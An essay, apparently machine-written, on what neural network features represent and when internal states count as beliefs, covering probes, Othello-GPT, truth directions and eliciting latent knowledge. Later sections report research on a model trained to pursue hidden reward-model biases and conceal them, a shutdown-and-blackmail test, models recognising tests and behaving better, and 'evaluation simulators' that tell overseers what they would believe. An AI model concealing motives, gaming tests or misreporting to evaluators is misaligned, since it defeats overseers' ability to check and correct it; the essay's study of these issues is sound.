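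Suppose engineers on Earth and Twin Earth train networks with the same design, random starting weights and training procedure. Their training texts also match letter for letter, because people wrote them all before anyone could tell H₂O from XYZ. The two networks will end up with identical weights, and each will have a feature that is active on talk of rain, rivers and thirst. If externalism is right, the feature represents H₂O in one network and XYZ in the other, although every ablation and steering experiment gives the same result in both.

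### Cappelen and Dever's proposal

Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, conclude that much interpretability research looks for content in the wrong place, because a network's content depends on its environment and the people around it. A banknote's value likewise comes from how people use it, so nobody could discover why it is valuable by examining its threads or molecules.

The banknote comparison supports a weaker conclusion than theirs. A cashier still has to look at a banknote to see how much it is worth. Similarly, a researcher has to look inside a network to find out which features it has, what activates them and what they do. Externalism implies only that these findings aren't enough to determine what the features represent.

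Cappelen and Dever's main example is a neural network called SmartCredit. A bank rejects Lucie's mortgage application because SmartCredit has given her a very poor credit score of 550. She wants to know what makes this number an assessment of her creditworthiness. The bank can show her the network's roughly 150,000 connections, but they don't explain this. With different training data, the same program could have learned to assess people's politics.

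Kripke's theory, as it stands, doesn't answer it either, because SmartCredit has never named anything and doesn't intend to use a term as other speakers do. Cappelen and Dever reply that these conditions describe only how humans connect words to things. They propose keeping the general pattern, in which some past event connects a state to part of the world, and dropping the conditions that only humans can meet.

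SmartCredit's outputs are about high risk because training anchors them to the programmers' labels for high risk. The programmers collect the records of past borrowers and label each one "high risk" or "low risk". Training then adjusts the network to bring its outputs closer to those labels.

What a network's output means can also depend on how its training data was made. Suppose a programmer, Pat, wrongly labels three reliable borrowers, A, B and C, as high risk. If the output's meaning depends on what the borrowers with that label have in common, it means "high risk, or one of A, B and C". If it depends on what Pat intended the label to mean, it just means "high risk". If Pat also makes up some borrowers, there is no fact about whether those invented people would have repaid a loan, so the output might mean "someone Pat would consider high risk".

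The formula that scores the network during training may also matter. Suppose SmartCredit assigns a probability *p* that a borrower is high risk, and the borrower really is. Two common penalties are

$$\text{Brier} = (1-p)^2, \qquad \text{log-loss} = -\log_{10} p$$

If *p*, the probability assigned to the actual outcome, falls from 0.01 to 0.001, the Brier penalty rises by less than 2%, from 0.980 to 0.998, while the log-loss (base 10) rises by 50%, from 2 to 3. Training with log-loss therefore discourages confident mistakes more strongly. Cappelen and Dever imagine that SmartCredit often makes such mistakes about bitcoin speculators. The simplest property that fits its outputs might then be "high risk" if the Brier score measures fit, but "bitcoin speculator or high risk" if log-loss does.

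Cappelen and Dever choose between such theories by asking which one would give the *interpreter* the most knowledge. If many applicants are bitcoin speculators, the bank may learn more by taking the output to mean "bitcoin speculator or high risk", since this will more often be true. If few are, "high risk" may be better because it is more informative. The content then depends on who applies for loans, even if the network and its training stay the same. That may suit a bank, but it is less useful to a researcher who wants to know what the network itself is tracking.

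SmartCredit is also an easier case than a language model's features. Cappelen and Dever concentrate on outputs, and SmartCredit's outputs are supposed to match labels, but nobody labels the situations in which an SAE feature should be active.

### Words, beliefs or things?

A language model learns mostly from text, so its features might represent words and how often they occur together, what people believe, or the things people write about. For example, a feature that is active on statements the model treats as true might be active on "people use only 10% of their brains", a common false belief. This activation is an error if the feature represents what is true of brains, but not if it represents which sentences are typical of the training text or which ones people believe.

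The argument that words depend on the outside world for their meaning goes back to the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, who asked whether someone who knows no Chinese could learn it from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Each definition would only lead to more symbols. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made a similar argument about an imaginary octopus that taps a telegraph cable between two castaways, learns the patterns in their messages, then cuts the cable and answers in place of one of them. Its replies may look sensible, but the octopus doesn't know that the word "coconut" refers to coconuts. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) also argues that models learn patterns in how people write about the world, not in the world itself.

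Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) argue in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that some of a language model's internal states can represent things in the world. On their account, which draws on teleosemantics, a state represents a thing only if it carries information about that thing and was selected for doing so.

The first condition is easier to meet. People who write about enriched uranium have some connection to it, however indirect, and their texts pass on information about it. Most of us also know about enriched uranium only from other people, but our thoughts are still about it.

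For the second condition, Coelho Mollo and Millière rely mainly on post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot. Typically, human raters compare pairs of answers, and training makes the model more likely to give the kind they prefer. If the raters judge only factual accuracy, training strengthens internal states that help the model give true answers, and those states gain the function of carrying information about the world.

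Coelho Mollo and Millière argue more tentatively that text prediction alone is sometimes enough to give a network's features content about the world. A situation can be described in many ways, so tracking the situation can be more efficient than memorising descriptions. Their best example is Othello-GPT, a small transformer trained on lists of moves to predict moves in the board game Othello. Researchers found directions in its activations that represent each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty". When they changed a square from "yours" to "mine" in the activations, the predicted moves changed to suit the new board. The moves fully determine the board, so a network can work out the position from the text, but no text determines the facts about uranium in this way. Coelho Mollo and Millière expect their argument to hold only in limited domains.

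The philosopher Jumbly Grindrod finds it odd that post-training, which contributes relatively little to a model's abilities, should determine whether its states are about anything. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that ability and content are separate, since many simple organisms have states with content. Suppose one network goes through both stages of training, and a second goes through text prediction only but happens to end up with the same weights. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that any state that got its content from post-training in the first network would lack that content in the second.

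### Does post-training select for truth or for agreement?

The 2026 paper *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* uses the same kind of theory but reaches a different conclusion. It argues that a model's features represent statistics about which words occur together before post-training, and that post-training shifts them towards representing what people believe. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, similarly objects that a language model is connected to the world only through its raters. Training selects a model's states for producing suitable language, whereas evolution selected animals' states for their role in activities such as feeding and fleeing.

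Suppose all the raters believe that people use only 10% of their brains. An answer that repeats this gets a high rating, so training strengthens the states that produced it. The ratings would have been different if the raters had believed something else, but not if only the facts about brains had been different. This suggests that training selects for agreement with the raters.

The uranium example suggests a reply. A pupil's marks also depend on what the teacher believes, but we don't conclude that a pupil learning about uranium is thinking about the teacher's beliefs. The comparison isn't perfect, because the pupil can also discover mistakes outside the classroom.

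In their 2026 blog post *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière discuss models that control robots and learn from images, body positions and movements. Training favours some of these models' states because those states help produce the intended results, so the selection doesn't depend only on somebody's opinion.

Giving a network images isn't enough to make its features represent things in the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière doubt that CLIP, a model that learned to match pictures with captions, represents anything beyond the patterns it needs for matching. So the Golden Gate Bridge feature may not represent the bridge, even though it is active on pictures as well as text.

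*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* argues that a system can be competent at understanding without representing the world. A feature that only tracks people's beliefs could still be useful to an interpreter, but labelling it "true" would be misleading when people are wrong.

### What the evidence from inside can settle

Goldstein and Levinstein are more confident that language models represent the world. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), they collect five conditions for representation from different philosophical theories and argue that language models meet all of them. Three of the conditions concern information, use and selection. The other two require that the model reasons with its internal states in familiar ways, and that the structure of those states mirrors the structure of what they represent.

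Probes identified the state of each square in Othello-GPT's games with an error rate of 1.7%. Goldstein and Levinstein recognise that a probe might have learned the rules of Othello and computed the board state itself. The interventions address this worry by showing that the network uses the information. But Goldstein and Levinstein also point out that Othello's rules are like a grammar that allows some moves and forbids others, so the result may provide little evidence about models of physical things.

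Some evidence suggests that language models capture structure in the physical world. Probes on Llama 2 recovered the locations of places and the dates of events, and the results closely matched real geography and history. In another experiment, researchers gave GPT-3, which had learned only from text, examples that paired the names of reddish colours with numerical codes. The model could then predict the codes for blues.

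This is good evidence that the models' states have a rich structure, but it doesn't clearly support the view that they represent things rather than words or beliefs. Writers tend to mention neighbouring cities together, so a map of word use could resemble a map of the world. In a related study, the structure of models' representations of colour words partly matched people's judgements of which colours look alike, as we'd also expect if the features represented human opinion. Goldstein and Levinstein themselves leave open exactly what in the world language models represent.

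### Could the outputs be meaningless?

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) raise a more radical objection in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*. They argue that even a model's sentences mean nothing, because words have meaning only if the speaker has certain intentions, and language models lack them.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that a speaker's intention helps determine what a word means. Suppose Sita sees a cricket bat stuck in a window, mistakes it for a flying mammal, and says "A bat is stuck in the window". Everyone else sees the cricket bat and assumes she means that. Yet most people would judge that what she said is false, so her intention seems to determine what "bat" means here. Hattiangadi and Schoubye extend the argument to all words, since any string of letters could have had a different meaning. "Boot" refers to footwear in Canada but can also refer to part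 of a car in Britain, and the speaker's intention helps determine which convention applies. They consider a model's outputs meaningless but accept that people can still learn truths from them.

Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, survey several accounts that don't require such intentions. Steffen Koch argues that a model's design can take their place, because engineers built the model to continue the patterns of use in its training text. Jessica Pepp holds that mechanical repetition is enough to pass on a word's reference. Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald compare models to cultural technologies whose outputs get their meaning from the human texts they draw on. Inherited meaning doesn't explain how a model can name something new, such as part of a picture it has just drawn with text characters. For such cases, Lederman and Mahowald consider attributing intentions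 to the model after all.

These replies work better for "Feynman" than for "bat", because a model that inherits the word "bat" inherits both its meanings. Interpretability might help distinguish them. Suppose a model has one feature for flying bats and another for cricket bats, only the first is active when it writes "bat", and swapping the two makes it go on to write about cricket. The active feature would then do at least part of what Sita's intention does. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could object that this assumes the features represent bats. But their argument would then depend on what features can represent, so it couldn't be used to show that features represent nothing.

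### Three ways for an interpreter to cope

Chalmers suggests three ways for an interpreter to deal with externalism:

- *Include the environment.* The interpreter uses facts about the network's surroundings as well as its internal states. It is hard to say in advance which facts to include, though, and some may be unknown.
- *Settle for narrow content.* This is content that depends only on a system's internal states. The "water" features of our two networks have the same narrow content, although their *wide* content, which depends on the environment, is different.
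- *Mix the two.* The interpreter uses environmental facts where they are available and relatively narrow descriptions elsewhere. For example, "the clear liquid around here" can replace "water" with little loss.

Narrow content is enough to predict what a network will do, because networks with identical weights respond the same way to the same input. A label that fits the feature in both networks therefore omits nothing useful for steering. But narrow content isn't enough to judge whether a network is right. If both networks produce the sentence "water contains hydrogen", the one on Earth is correct, while the one on Twin Earth is wrong if XYZ contains no hydrogen.

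One theory that could supply narrow content holds that a concept gets its meaning from its role in a web of related concepts. Millière and Buckner report that Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill use this theory to argue that language models can learn meanings from text. Piantadosi and Hill note that "perpetual motion machine" is meaningful although no such machine exists. But if meaning depends on the whole web, changing any part of it could change every meaning. Fine-tuning a model on cookery might then alter the content of its Golden Gate Bridge feature. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) combines the two approaches. It argues that people leave patterns in text when they use words to refer to things, and that training turns these patterns into stable numerical relations inside the model.

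The mixed option seems the most practical for labelling features, but "the clear liquid around here" needs adjusting. A network can run on servers in several countries at once, so it isn't obvious where "here" is. "The clear liquid that the training texts call 'water'" avoids this problem and makes clear that the label depends on those texts.

### What to record besides the activations

An interpreter who wants to claim that a feature represents a particular thing in the world would need to record at least:

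- *The source of the training text.* This includes who or what the texts that activate the feature are about. Two people can share a name, and the activations may not reveal which of them the writers meant.
- *The standard of correction.* The record should state what raters, labels or automatic tests rewarded, and where they are known to be wrong.
- *The network's ancestry.* Cappelen and Dever imagine a network in Oslo that learned to recognise ducks, and a copy of it that somebody emails to Austin. The copy's link to the original is a good reason to say that it is about ducks too. The case is less clear if programmers change the weights of a detector for one species of duck, without further training photographs, so that it detects another.
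- *Later training.* Cappelen and Dever also describe a cancer detector that keeps adjusting its categories after its initial training. If it starts to disagree with its original labels, it may have become better at detecting cancer, found a more useful medical category, or begun to track something irrelevant.
- *The rest of the system.* In their blog post, Coelho Mollo and Millière ask whether it is the language model or the larger system that has content when the model works with external memory and tools. If a feature gets its information from a camera or a database, the interpreter should say so.

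Even with a complete record, an interpreter might not find a familiar name for a feature's content. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that a model's training is so unlike human learning that some of its contents may not match any human concept. Cappelen and Dever think researchers are tempted to attribute strange contents to networks because they look only at the computations inside. The record could help decide between these views in a particular case. If the feature's activity during training fits an ordinary category that the labels or ratings rewarded, the interpreter has little reason to give it an exotic content. If no ordinary category explains why training kept the feature, the interpreter may have to describe what it tracks without naming it.

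## When does an internal state count as a belief?

Saying that a model *believes* something means specifying both a content and the stance the model takes towards it. A researcher who knows exactly what a feature tracks knows only the content. A feature for earthquakes, for example, might be active because the model predicts an earthquake, is writing a story about one, or is describing what a seismologist expects.

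### Concepts, propositions and attitudes

Chalmers imagines a model in which the concepts *kill* and *humans* are both active. The model could be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans", and we can't tell which from the active concepts alone. A proposition combines concepts into something that can be true or false, such as "members of this group are often refused loans". We also need to know the model's attitude to the proposition. A bank's model that believes the proposition about loans has learned about discrimination, but a model that has it as a goal will discriminate.

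Belief and desire are propositional attitudes, and so is credence, a degree of belief between 0 and 1. You have a standing belief that Paris is in France even while asleep, but you only sometimes actively judge that it is. In a network, the weights would hold standing beliefs and the activations would hold active judgements. Most of the methods in this section read activations, so they test for judgements.

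Identifying propositions takes more than identifying concepts. If a text says that Greg lives in Italy and Maria lives in Japan, a list of the active concepts (Greg, Italy, Maria and Japan) doesn't show who lives where. Chalmers describes work by Feng and others, who trained one probe to find names, another to find countries, and a third to find which name and country belong together. The output is a proposition such as "Greg lives in Italy". The method finds only the kinds of proposition that the researchers planned for.

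A feature can also reflect a property of the model itself. Templeton and colleagues found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that they associated with sycophancy, or excessive flattery. It might correspond to any of the following:

- a concept, *sycophancy*, which would also be active when the model reads about a flatterer;
- a proposition, such as "this answer is sycophantic";
- an attitude, such as the goal of flattering the user;
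- a property of the model, such as a tendency to flatter.

Chalmers points out that a person can be sycophantic without having the concept of sycophancy, and the same may be true of a model.

Research on emotions illustrates the difference between representing a state and being in it. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotions. For each emotion, they averaged the model's activations over the stories and subtracted the average across all emotions. The resulting vectors responded to more than emotional words. When a user mentioned taking a dose of Tylenol for back pain, the vectors' activity changed as the dose went from safe to dangerous. The "desperate" vector was active when the desperate person was the user, who had lost their savings and received an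 eviction notice.

The vectors also affected Sonnet's choices. The researchers had it compare 64 activities in pairs and gave each activity an Elo score, a rating used in chess. Steering with the "blissful" vector raised an activity's score by 212 points on average, and steering with "hostile" lowered it by 303. But they added the vectors only at the words naming the activity, so Sonnet may have preferred activities it associated with bliss without being blissful itself.

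Sofroniew and colleagues call such effects "functional emotions" and do not claim that Claude feels anything. They also found that the vectors alone do not track any one character's emotional state, including the assistant's. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) concludes that the evidence concerns emotion concepts, not complete emotions. Goldenberg's *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) asks what more Claude's states would have to do to serve the functions of human emotions. So a concept can be active and influence the model's choices without describing the model's own state.

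### How a probe works

Most research on belief in language models uses probes. A small study of Google's Gemma 3 4B, Lee (2026), in *When Language Describes the Impossible*, shows the usual steps:

1. *Collect labelled inputs.* Lee took 17 philosophical puzzles, such as a square circle, and wrote each in four ways. A similar but coherent sentence accompanied each puzzle, which made 85 inputs in all.
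2. *Record activations.* Lee ran the model on each input and saved the residual stream at the last token before the answer.
3. *Train the probe.* For each layer, Lee fitted a classifier that estimates the probability that the sentence is incoherent.
4. *Test it on new inputs.* All five versions of a puzzle stayed together, so the probe never trained on one wording and then faced another wording of the same puzzle.

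The classifier is

$$\hat{y} = \sigma(\mathbf{w}^\top\mathbf{h} + b)$$

where $\mathbf{h}$ is the activation vector, training sets the direction $\mathbf{w}$ and the constant $b$, and $\sigma$ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. The probe never receives the sentence itself.

The probe's balanced accuracy rose from 0.50 at the input, which is no better than guessing, to 0.79 at layer 18 of 34. Because a probe can succeed by picking up something superficial, its score has to be compared with others. A classifier that used only prompt length reached 0.54, and classifiers based on words or letters reached at most 0.52. Lee also shuffled the labels within each puzzle 1,999 times, and no shuffle did as well as the real labels. However, only the added sentences were coherent, so the probe may have detected some other difference between them and the puzzles.

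A probe for belief also needs labels that match the model's own answers, including its mistakes, but researchers usually train truth probes on correct answers. Lee trained a second probe to predict the model's own verdict, so its labels differ from the first probe's wherever the model is wrong. The second probe reached 0.92, although the model called only 12 of the 85 sentences coherent.

### The Othello board

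The best-known probing experiment studies Othello-GPT, a network that learned to predict moves in the board game Othello from lists of moves such as "F5, D6, C3". It avoids many of these difficulties because researchers know everything about the game. Othello is a two-player game on a board of 64 squares. A player places a disc so that it traps a line of the opponent's discs between two of their own, and the trapped discs change colour. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) reports that nobody gave the network the rules or told it that there was a board, and that there are far too many possible games to memorise.

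The first probes classified each square as black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%. Their accuracy alone doesn't show that the model used this information, so the researchers also edited the activations so that the probe classified one square differently, then let the model continue.

Suppose it is Black's turn, with a black disc on D4, a white disc on E4, and F4 empty. Black can play F4 because this traps the white disc. If an intervention makes the disc on E4 black, there is nothing left to trap on that line, and F4 should become less likely. In the experiments, the predictions changed to suit the altered board, so the model was using the information that the probes had found.

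The original probes were small neural networks. Linear probes did much worse at telling black from white, so the model seemed to store the board in a complicated form. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) studied the same model and found that linear probes worked well when they classified discs as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours").

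A little algebra shows why. Let *m* be 1 if a disc is "mine" and −1 if it is "yours", and let *p* be 1 if Black is about to move and −1 if White is. The disc is black when *m* and *p* are equal. A linear probe that reads colour from these two quantities computes $w_1m + w_2p + b$, which must be positive for black discs and negative for white ones:

$$w_1 + w_2 + b > 0, \qquad -w_1 - w_2 + b > 0$$

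$$w_1 - w_2 + b < 0, \qquad -w_1 + w_2 + b < 0$$

Adding the first pair gives $b > 0$, and adding the second gives $b < 0$, so no such probe exists. A probe for "mine" only has to read *m*.

The labels "mine" and "yours" also suit the model's task. The model predicts moves for both players, and each player must trap the other's discs between their own. With these labels, the model can use the same computation on every turn.

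Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, treat the Othello case as a warning that researchers may project their own concepts onto a model. If researchers had tried only linear probes for black and white pieces, they might have concluded that the model had no clear representation of the board. Some of the main findings do seem to generalise. As evidence, Friedman and Duede cite *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025), which used about 133,000 championship games and 24 million synthetic ones.

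### Four conditions on belief

Othello has 64 squares with known contents, but a language model might have beliefs about almost anything. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, ask what an internal state would need in order to play the role of belief there. Economists can find out what people believe by offering them bets, but a language model can't collect its winnings. Researchers can, however, inspect and change all of its activations. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore look for an internal tag that marks sentences as true or false, and propose four conditions, each of which a state can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

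- *Accuracy.* The tag should mostly be right on questions where we would expect the model to know the answer. If it isn't, true beliefs can't explain the model's success.
- *Coherence.* The tags should fit together. A sentence and its negation should get opposite tags, a rewording should get the same one, and the method should also work on combinations such as "Paris is in France and Proust was French".
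- *Uniformity.* The same way of reading the tag should work for different subjects, such as cities and numbers.
- *Use.* The model should rely on the tag to decide what to write. Suppose it recommends taking an umbrella in the rain. If we change its tag for "umbrellas keep people dry" to false, it should recommend something else.

Early probes met some of these conditions and failed others. In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained probes on true and false statements and reported high accuracy. Their statements included "Paris is the capital of France" but no negations such as "Paris is not the capital of France". When Levinstein and Herrmann added negated sentences to a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, so the probes had been detecting something other than truth.

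Burns and others had tried using coherence instead, searching for a direction that yields consistent answers for a sentence and its negation. This requires no labels, because consistency can be checked without knowing which sentence is true. For example, the number of stars in the Milky Way must be either even or odd, though nobody knows which. But many other properties are coherent too, such as being true in some fictional world. Levinstein and Herrmann found that this method was also unreliable when they reworded sentences with negations.

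Marks and Tegmark found clearer evidence of truth directions in larger models, and they could change whether a model treated a statement as true by altering the model's activations. But the direction sometimes differed between affirmative and negated statements about cities, which counts against the idea that models represent truth uniformly.

Bürger and others offered an explanation in 2024. As Friedman and Duede report, they found two directions: a general truth direction $\mathbf{g}$, and another, $\mathbf{s}$, that depends on whether the sentence is affirmative or negated. In simplified form, the part of the activation that depends on truth is

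$$\mathbf{h} = \tau\,\mathbf{g} + \tau q\,\mathbf{s}$$

where $\tau$ is 1 for a true sentence and −1 for a false one, and *q* is 1 for an affirmative sentence and −1 for a negated one. A probe trained only on affirmative sentences will tend to learn the direction $\mathbf{g} + \mathbf{s}$. On a negated sentence, it then reads

$$\tau(\mathbf{g} - \mathbf{s})\cdot(\mathbf{g} + \mathbf{s}) = \tau\left(\|\mathbf{g}\|^2 - \|\mathbf{s}\|^2\right)$$

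If the two directions are equally long, the result is zero for true and false sentences alike, and the probe does no better than chance. If $\mathbf{s}$ is longer, the probe labels true negated sentences as false and false ones as true. This fits the drop to between 40% and 60% but can't fully explain it, because some of the failing probes had trained on other negated sentences. A probe that uses only $\mathbf{g}$ avoids the problem.

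More recent results give more support to the view that models have beliefs. Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, tested all four conditions, using probes on the residual stream and on single attention heads (the separate parts of an attention layer). Large models did well on accuracy, but coherence was only moderate. Steering along the probes' directions reliably changed what the models did, which supports the use condition. Probes trained on varied data found directions that worked across subjects, so the earlier failures of uniformity may be partly due to narrow training sets.

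*Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) also found that models rarely met a formal standard of coherence exactly. It proposes measuring how far they depart from the standard and which beliefs change most easily with context. This seems reasonable, since people's beliefs aren't perfectly coherent either. But if a model's tag for a sentence changes when somebody rewords the sentence, we have little reason to say which answer the model believes.

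Some apparent evidence about a model's beliefs is actually about the input. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) examines a task in which a model has to predict which of two conflicting beliefs will dominate. Probes given only the initial vectors for the names involved, before the model had processed any context, did at least as well as the model, probably because the answer depends on how common a name is. An earlier study of this task had also changed the model's predictions by injecting a vector, but this shows only that the vector has an effect, not that the model was monitoring its own beliefs.

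### Facts implanted in a model

When a model's beliefs are true, it is hard to tell whether a probe detects the beliefs or merely the truth. False beliefs would help distinguish the two, and researchers can try to create them. Chalmers describes an experiment in which Meng and others located the layers of the language model GPT-J that matter most for completing "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". They then changed one middle layer so that the model answered "Rome". The edited model also advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome, as we would expect if it believed the tower was there.

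But the change did not work in reverse. The model did not complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower". Such edits also seem to depend on particular words, since the model handles "cheese" and the French "fromage" separately. The edit therefore meets the condition of use better than the condition of coherence.

Training can implant a much larger falsehood. The model from the earlier audit, which had a hidden motive, was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5. Researchers had trained it on documents about an invented University of Oxford study. The study listed 52 biases supposedly shared by all reward models, the systems that score answers during training. One was a preference for recipes containing chocolate. Further training taught Haiku to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so.

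Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then trained a natural language autoencoder (NLA), which describes activations in words, on ordinary text that didn't mention the study. They applied it to nine prompts, including "What is your hidden goal?" and a request for an omelette recipe. Its descriptions referred to biases in reward models and sometimes named the Oxford study. But the NLA started as a copy of the altered model, so its weights may already have contained information about the study. An NLA trained at a later layer mentioned particular biases but never reward models.

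This is good evidence that Haiku had learned about the invented study and that the information was active when it began to reply. It is weaker evidence that Haiku *believed* the study, because a model can also represent a claim as fiction or as somebody else's opinion. If told that Anna thinks a red cup is blue, a capable model can correctly give both Anna's belief and the cup's actual colour. Acting on the 47 biases isn't conclusive evidence of belief either, because the researchers had trained Haiku to do so. The other five biases offer a better test, since a model that acted on those would probably be drawing on the documents.

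### Did the model believe it was in a test?

Researchers know the content of a false belief they implant in a model, but they have no such record for beliefs the model forms itself. Some of these matter a great deal, because a model that recognises a safety test may behave better than it would elsewhere. In one such test, Claude Opus 4.6 learns that an engineer called Kyle is going to shut it down and is having an affair. In the example Fraser-Taliente and colleagues present, Opus did not blackmail Kyle, and its written reasoning never mentioned a test. But the NLA's description of its activations included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

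We can't check this description against what Opus really believed. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues instead changed things that ought to affect the belief, and checked whether the NLA's descriptions changed too. For each conversation, they took descriptions at 50 random points in the model's replies. If another model judged that any of the 50 showed awareness of a test, they counted the conversation as aware. They made three comparisons:

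- *Tests and real use.* The measure flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding conversations, or 4%. It flagged more than 5% of conversations on 10 of 16 tests, and on 7 of those 10 the model never said that it suspected a test.
- *Steering.* The researchers built a vector from the difference between a prompt saying that the model was in a test and a similar prompt that didn't. Adding the vector increased measured awareness on all six tests they tried, and subtracting it reduced awareness.
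- *Realistic rewrites.* They had Claude make the prompts for 11 tests more realistic. For instance, a multiple-choice chemistry question became a message from somebody who had just made a compound in the lab. Awareness fell or stayed the same on all 11, although several of the differences were small enough to be chance.

These results make it hard to dismiss the descriptions as invention, but they are weaker evidence that the model believes it is being tested, rather than only representing the concept of a test. Both of the flagged coding conversations were about designing tests, so the concept was active even though the model had no reason to believe it was being tested. The measure also counted descriptions such as "GPQA-style question", which refers to a well-known set of science questions. A model could recognise the style of these questions without believing it was being tested, just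 as a student can recognise an exam-style question while doing homework. The steering vector came from prompts that mention testing, so adding it could activate the concept without changing what the model believes.

The percentages depend on the number of points sampled. If the NLA wrongly suggested awareness at one point in a thousand, and the errors were independent, the chance of flagging a conversation would be

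$$1 - 0.999^{50} \approx 4.9\%$$

With 500 points, it would be about 39%. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend the measure for comparing tests, not for estimating how confident a model is. The measure can also miss awareness. On the blackmail test, Opus mentioned its suspicions more often than the NLA's descriptions did, and even descriptions taken right beside such a remark did not show awareness.

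A simpler method is to ask the model afterwards whether it was in a test. But the question may prompt it to work out something it hadn't considered before, and a deceptive model could lie. The most useful further evidence would show whether the state affects Opus's behavior. If removing the state made Opus behave as it does with real users, and removing other test-related states did not, that would support calling the state a belief.

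### Belief or acceptance?

A state that guides behaviour might not be a belief. A defence lawyer may plan a case assuming that the client is innocent without believing it. The philosopher Michael Bratman calls this attitude *acceptance*. Friedman and Duede argue that probes can't tell whether a language model believes a claim or merely accepts it, because an accepted claim, like a believed one, can influence the output, apply to many subjects and fit with other claims.

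Philosophers distinguish belief from acceptance by what changes them. Beliefs respond to evidence and stay much the same from one context to another, while acceptance also depends on what is at stake. A lawyer who assumes that a client is innocent while defending them will stop assuming it when deciding whether to lend them money. A model might likewise treat every unusual request as a possible test because this is a safe policy, however likely it estimates a test to be. To tell whether the model's state is a belief or an acceptance, researchers would have to vary the evidence and the stakes separately and see which of them affects it.

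Friedman and Duede therefore want to start with behaviour. They propose an "ecologically sensitive behavioral analysis", in which researchers would study what models do in many realistic settings and use tools such as probes to help explain the patterns. They compare this with neuroscience, where researchers need to understand an animal's behaviour before they can say what its neurons contribute to it. Studying models in many settings would also help if their beliefs are fragmented, so that a model judges a claim true in one context and false in another.

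*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) develops a test for whether a model acts on a belief. If it does, a single number, the model's credence, should be enough to predict its answers to many different questions. The paper applies the test to screening for kidney disease, the deception game Werewolf, and forecasts of social science experiments.

Suppose a model puts a patient's chance of disease at 30%. If screening costs $C$ and finding the disease is worth $B$, the model should recommend screening whenever $0.3B > C$. If it recommends screening only when $0.1B > C$, its advice fits a credence of 10%. No single probability fits both answers, so it is unclear what the model believes. If its stated estimate also changed with the cost of screening while the evidence stayed the same, that would look more like acceptance than belief.

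The objection is strong against probes trained in a single setting, but it does not apply to studying a model's internal states in general. Researchers can take probe readings while they vary the stakes, and if a reading stayed constant while the model's choices changed, that would be evidence of a belief behind those choices. Behavioural evidence also has limits. Goldstein and Levinstein think that belief requires stable dispositions to act, and they find the evidence that language models have them suggestive but inconclusive. Behaviour is also least informative when a model is trying to hide what it believes.

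### Can training make a model report its beliefs?

It would be easier to learn what a model believes if we could train it to tell us. In 2021, Christiano and others named the problem of how to do this *eliciting latent knowledge*. "Latent" facts are those the people asking the questions can't observe. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves that a large class of training methods can't guarantee a solution.

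Some researchers distinguish honesty from truthfulness. An answer is truthful if it is true, and honest if it is what the model considers most probable. A referee who trusts a linesman's mistaken call makes an honest decision, but not a truthful one. If a model understands its environment well enough and has enough information to work out the answer, its honest answer will also be true, so rewarding true answers may seem enough to make it honest.

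Suppose a model has to say whether pieces of computer code are correct, and an engineer grades its answers. During training, the code is simple enough for the engineer to grade every answer correctly. The model could then learn either of two policies:

- say whether the code is correct;
- say whether the engineer would *think* that it is correct.

Both policies get full marks on every training example, so the grades give no reason to prefer one of them. They come apart later, when the code contains a bug too subtle for the engineer to notice. Friedl and colleagues call a model with the second policy an *evaluation simulator*. Their main theorem says that training may produce one, even if the grades are always correct during training, provided that:

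- rewards depend only on things the evaluator can observe;
- the evaluator would make mistakes in some situations outside training;
- the training method is indifferent between all models that perform perfectly in training.

A second theorem covers an evaluator who already makes mistakes during training. If the mistakes follow a pattern the model can learn, every fully capable model will be an evaluation simulator, because repeating the evaluator's errors earns a higher reward than answering honestly. Random mistakes don't necessarily have this effect.

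The proofs also assume that the model and its developers divide the world into the same variables, and that each question clearly refers to one of them. The Othello model shows why this may fail, since its developers asked about black and white while it represented "mine" and "yours". Dropping the assumption would probably make the problem harder, because it isn't clear what would count as an honest answer to a question that matches none of the model's variables.

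The main theorem shows that good grades can't guarantee an honest model, but not that honest models are impossible or even unlikely. Real training methods may favour some policies over others, such as simpler ones, and a policy of reporting the model's own best guess could be simpler than one that also predicts what an engineer would think of it. Nobody has shown that it is, and for some questions the engineer's opinion may be easier to predict than the truth.

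Developers could also reward a model partly for what happens inside it, which the theorem leaves open because its limits apply to training based on behaviour alone. Friedl and colleagues suggest using interpretability methods for this. But if researchers train a truth probe on the engineer's grades, "correct" and "the engineer would think it correct" will again match on every example. Researchers need some other reason to think the probe has found "correct" before it can help make the model honest.

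## How does the principle of charity choose between interpretations?

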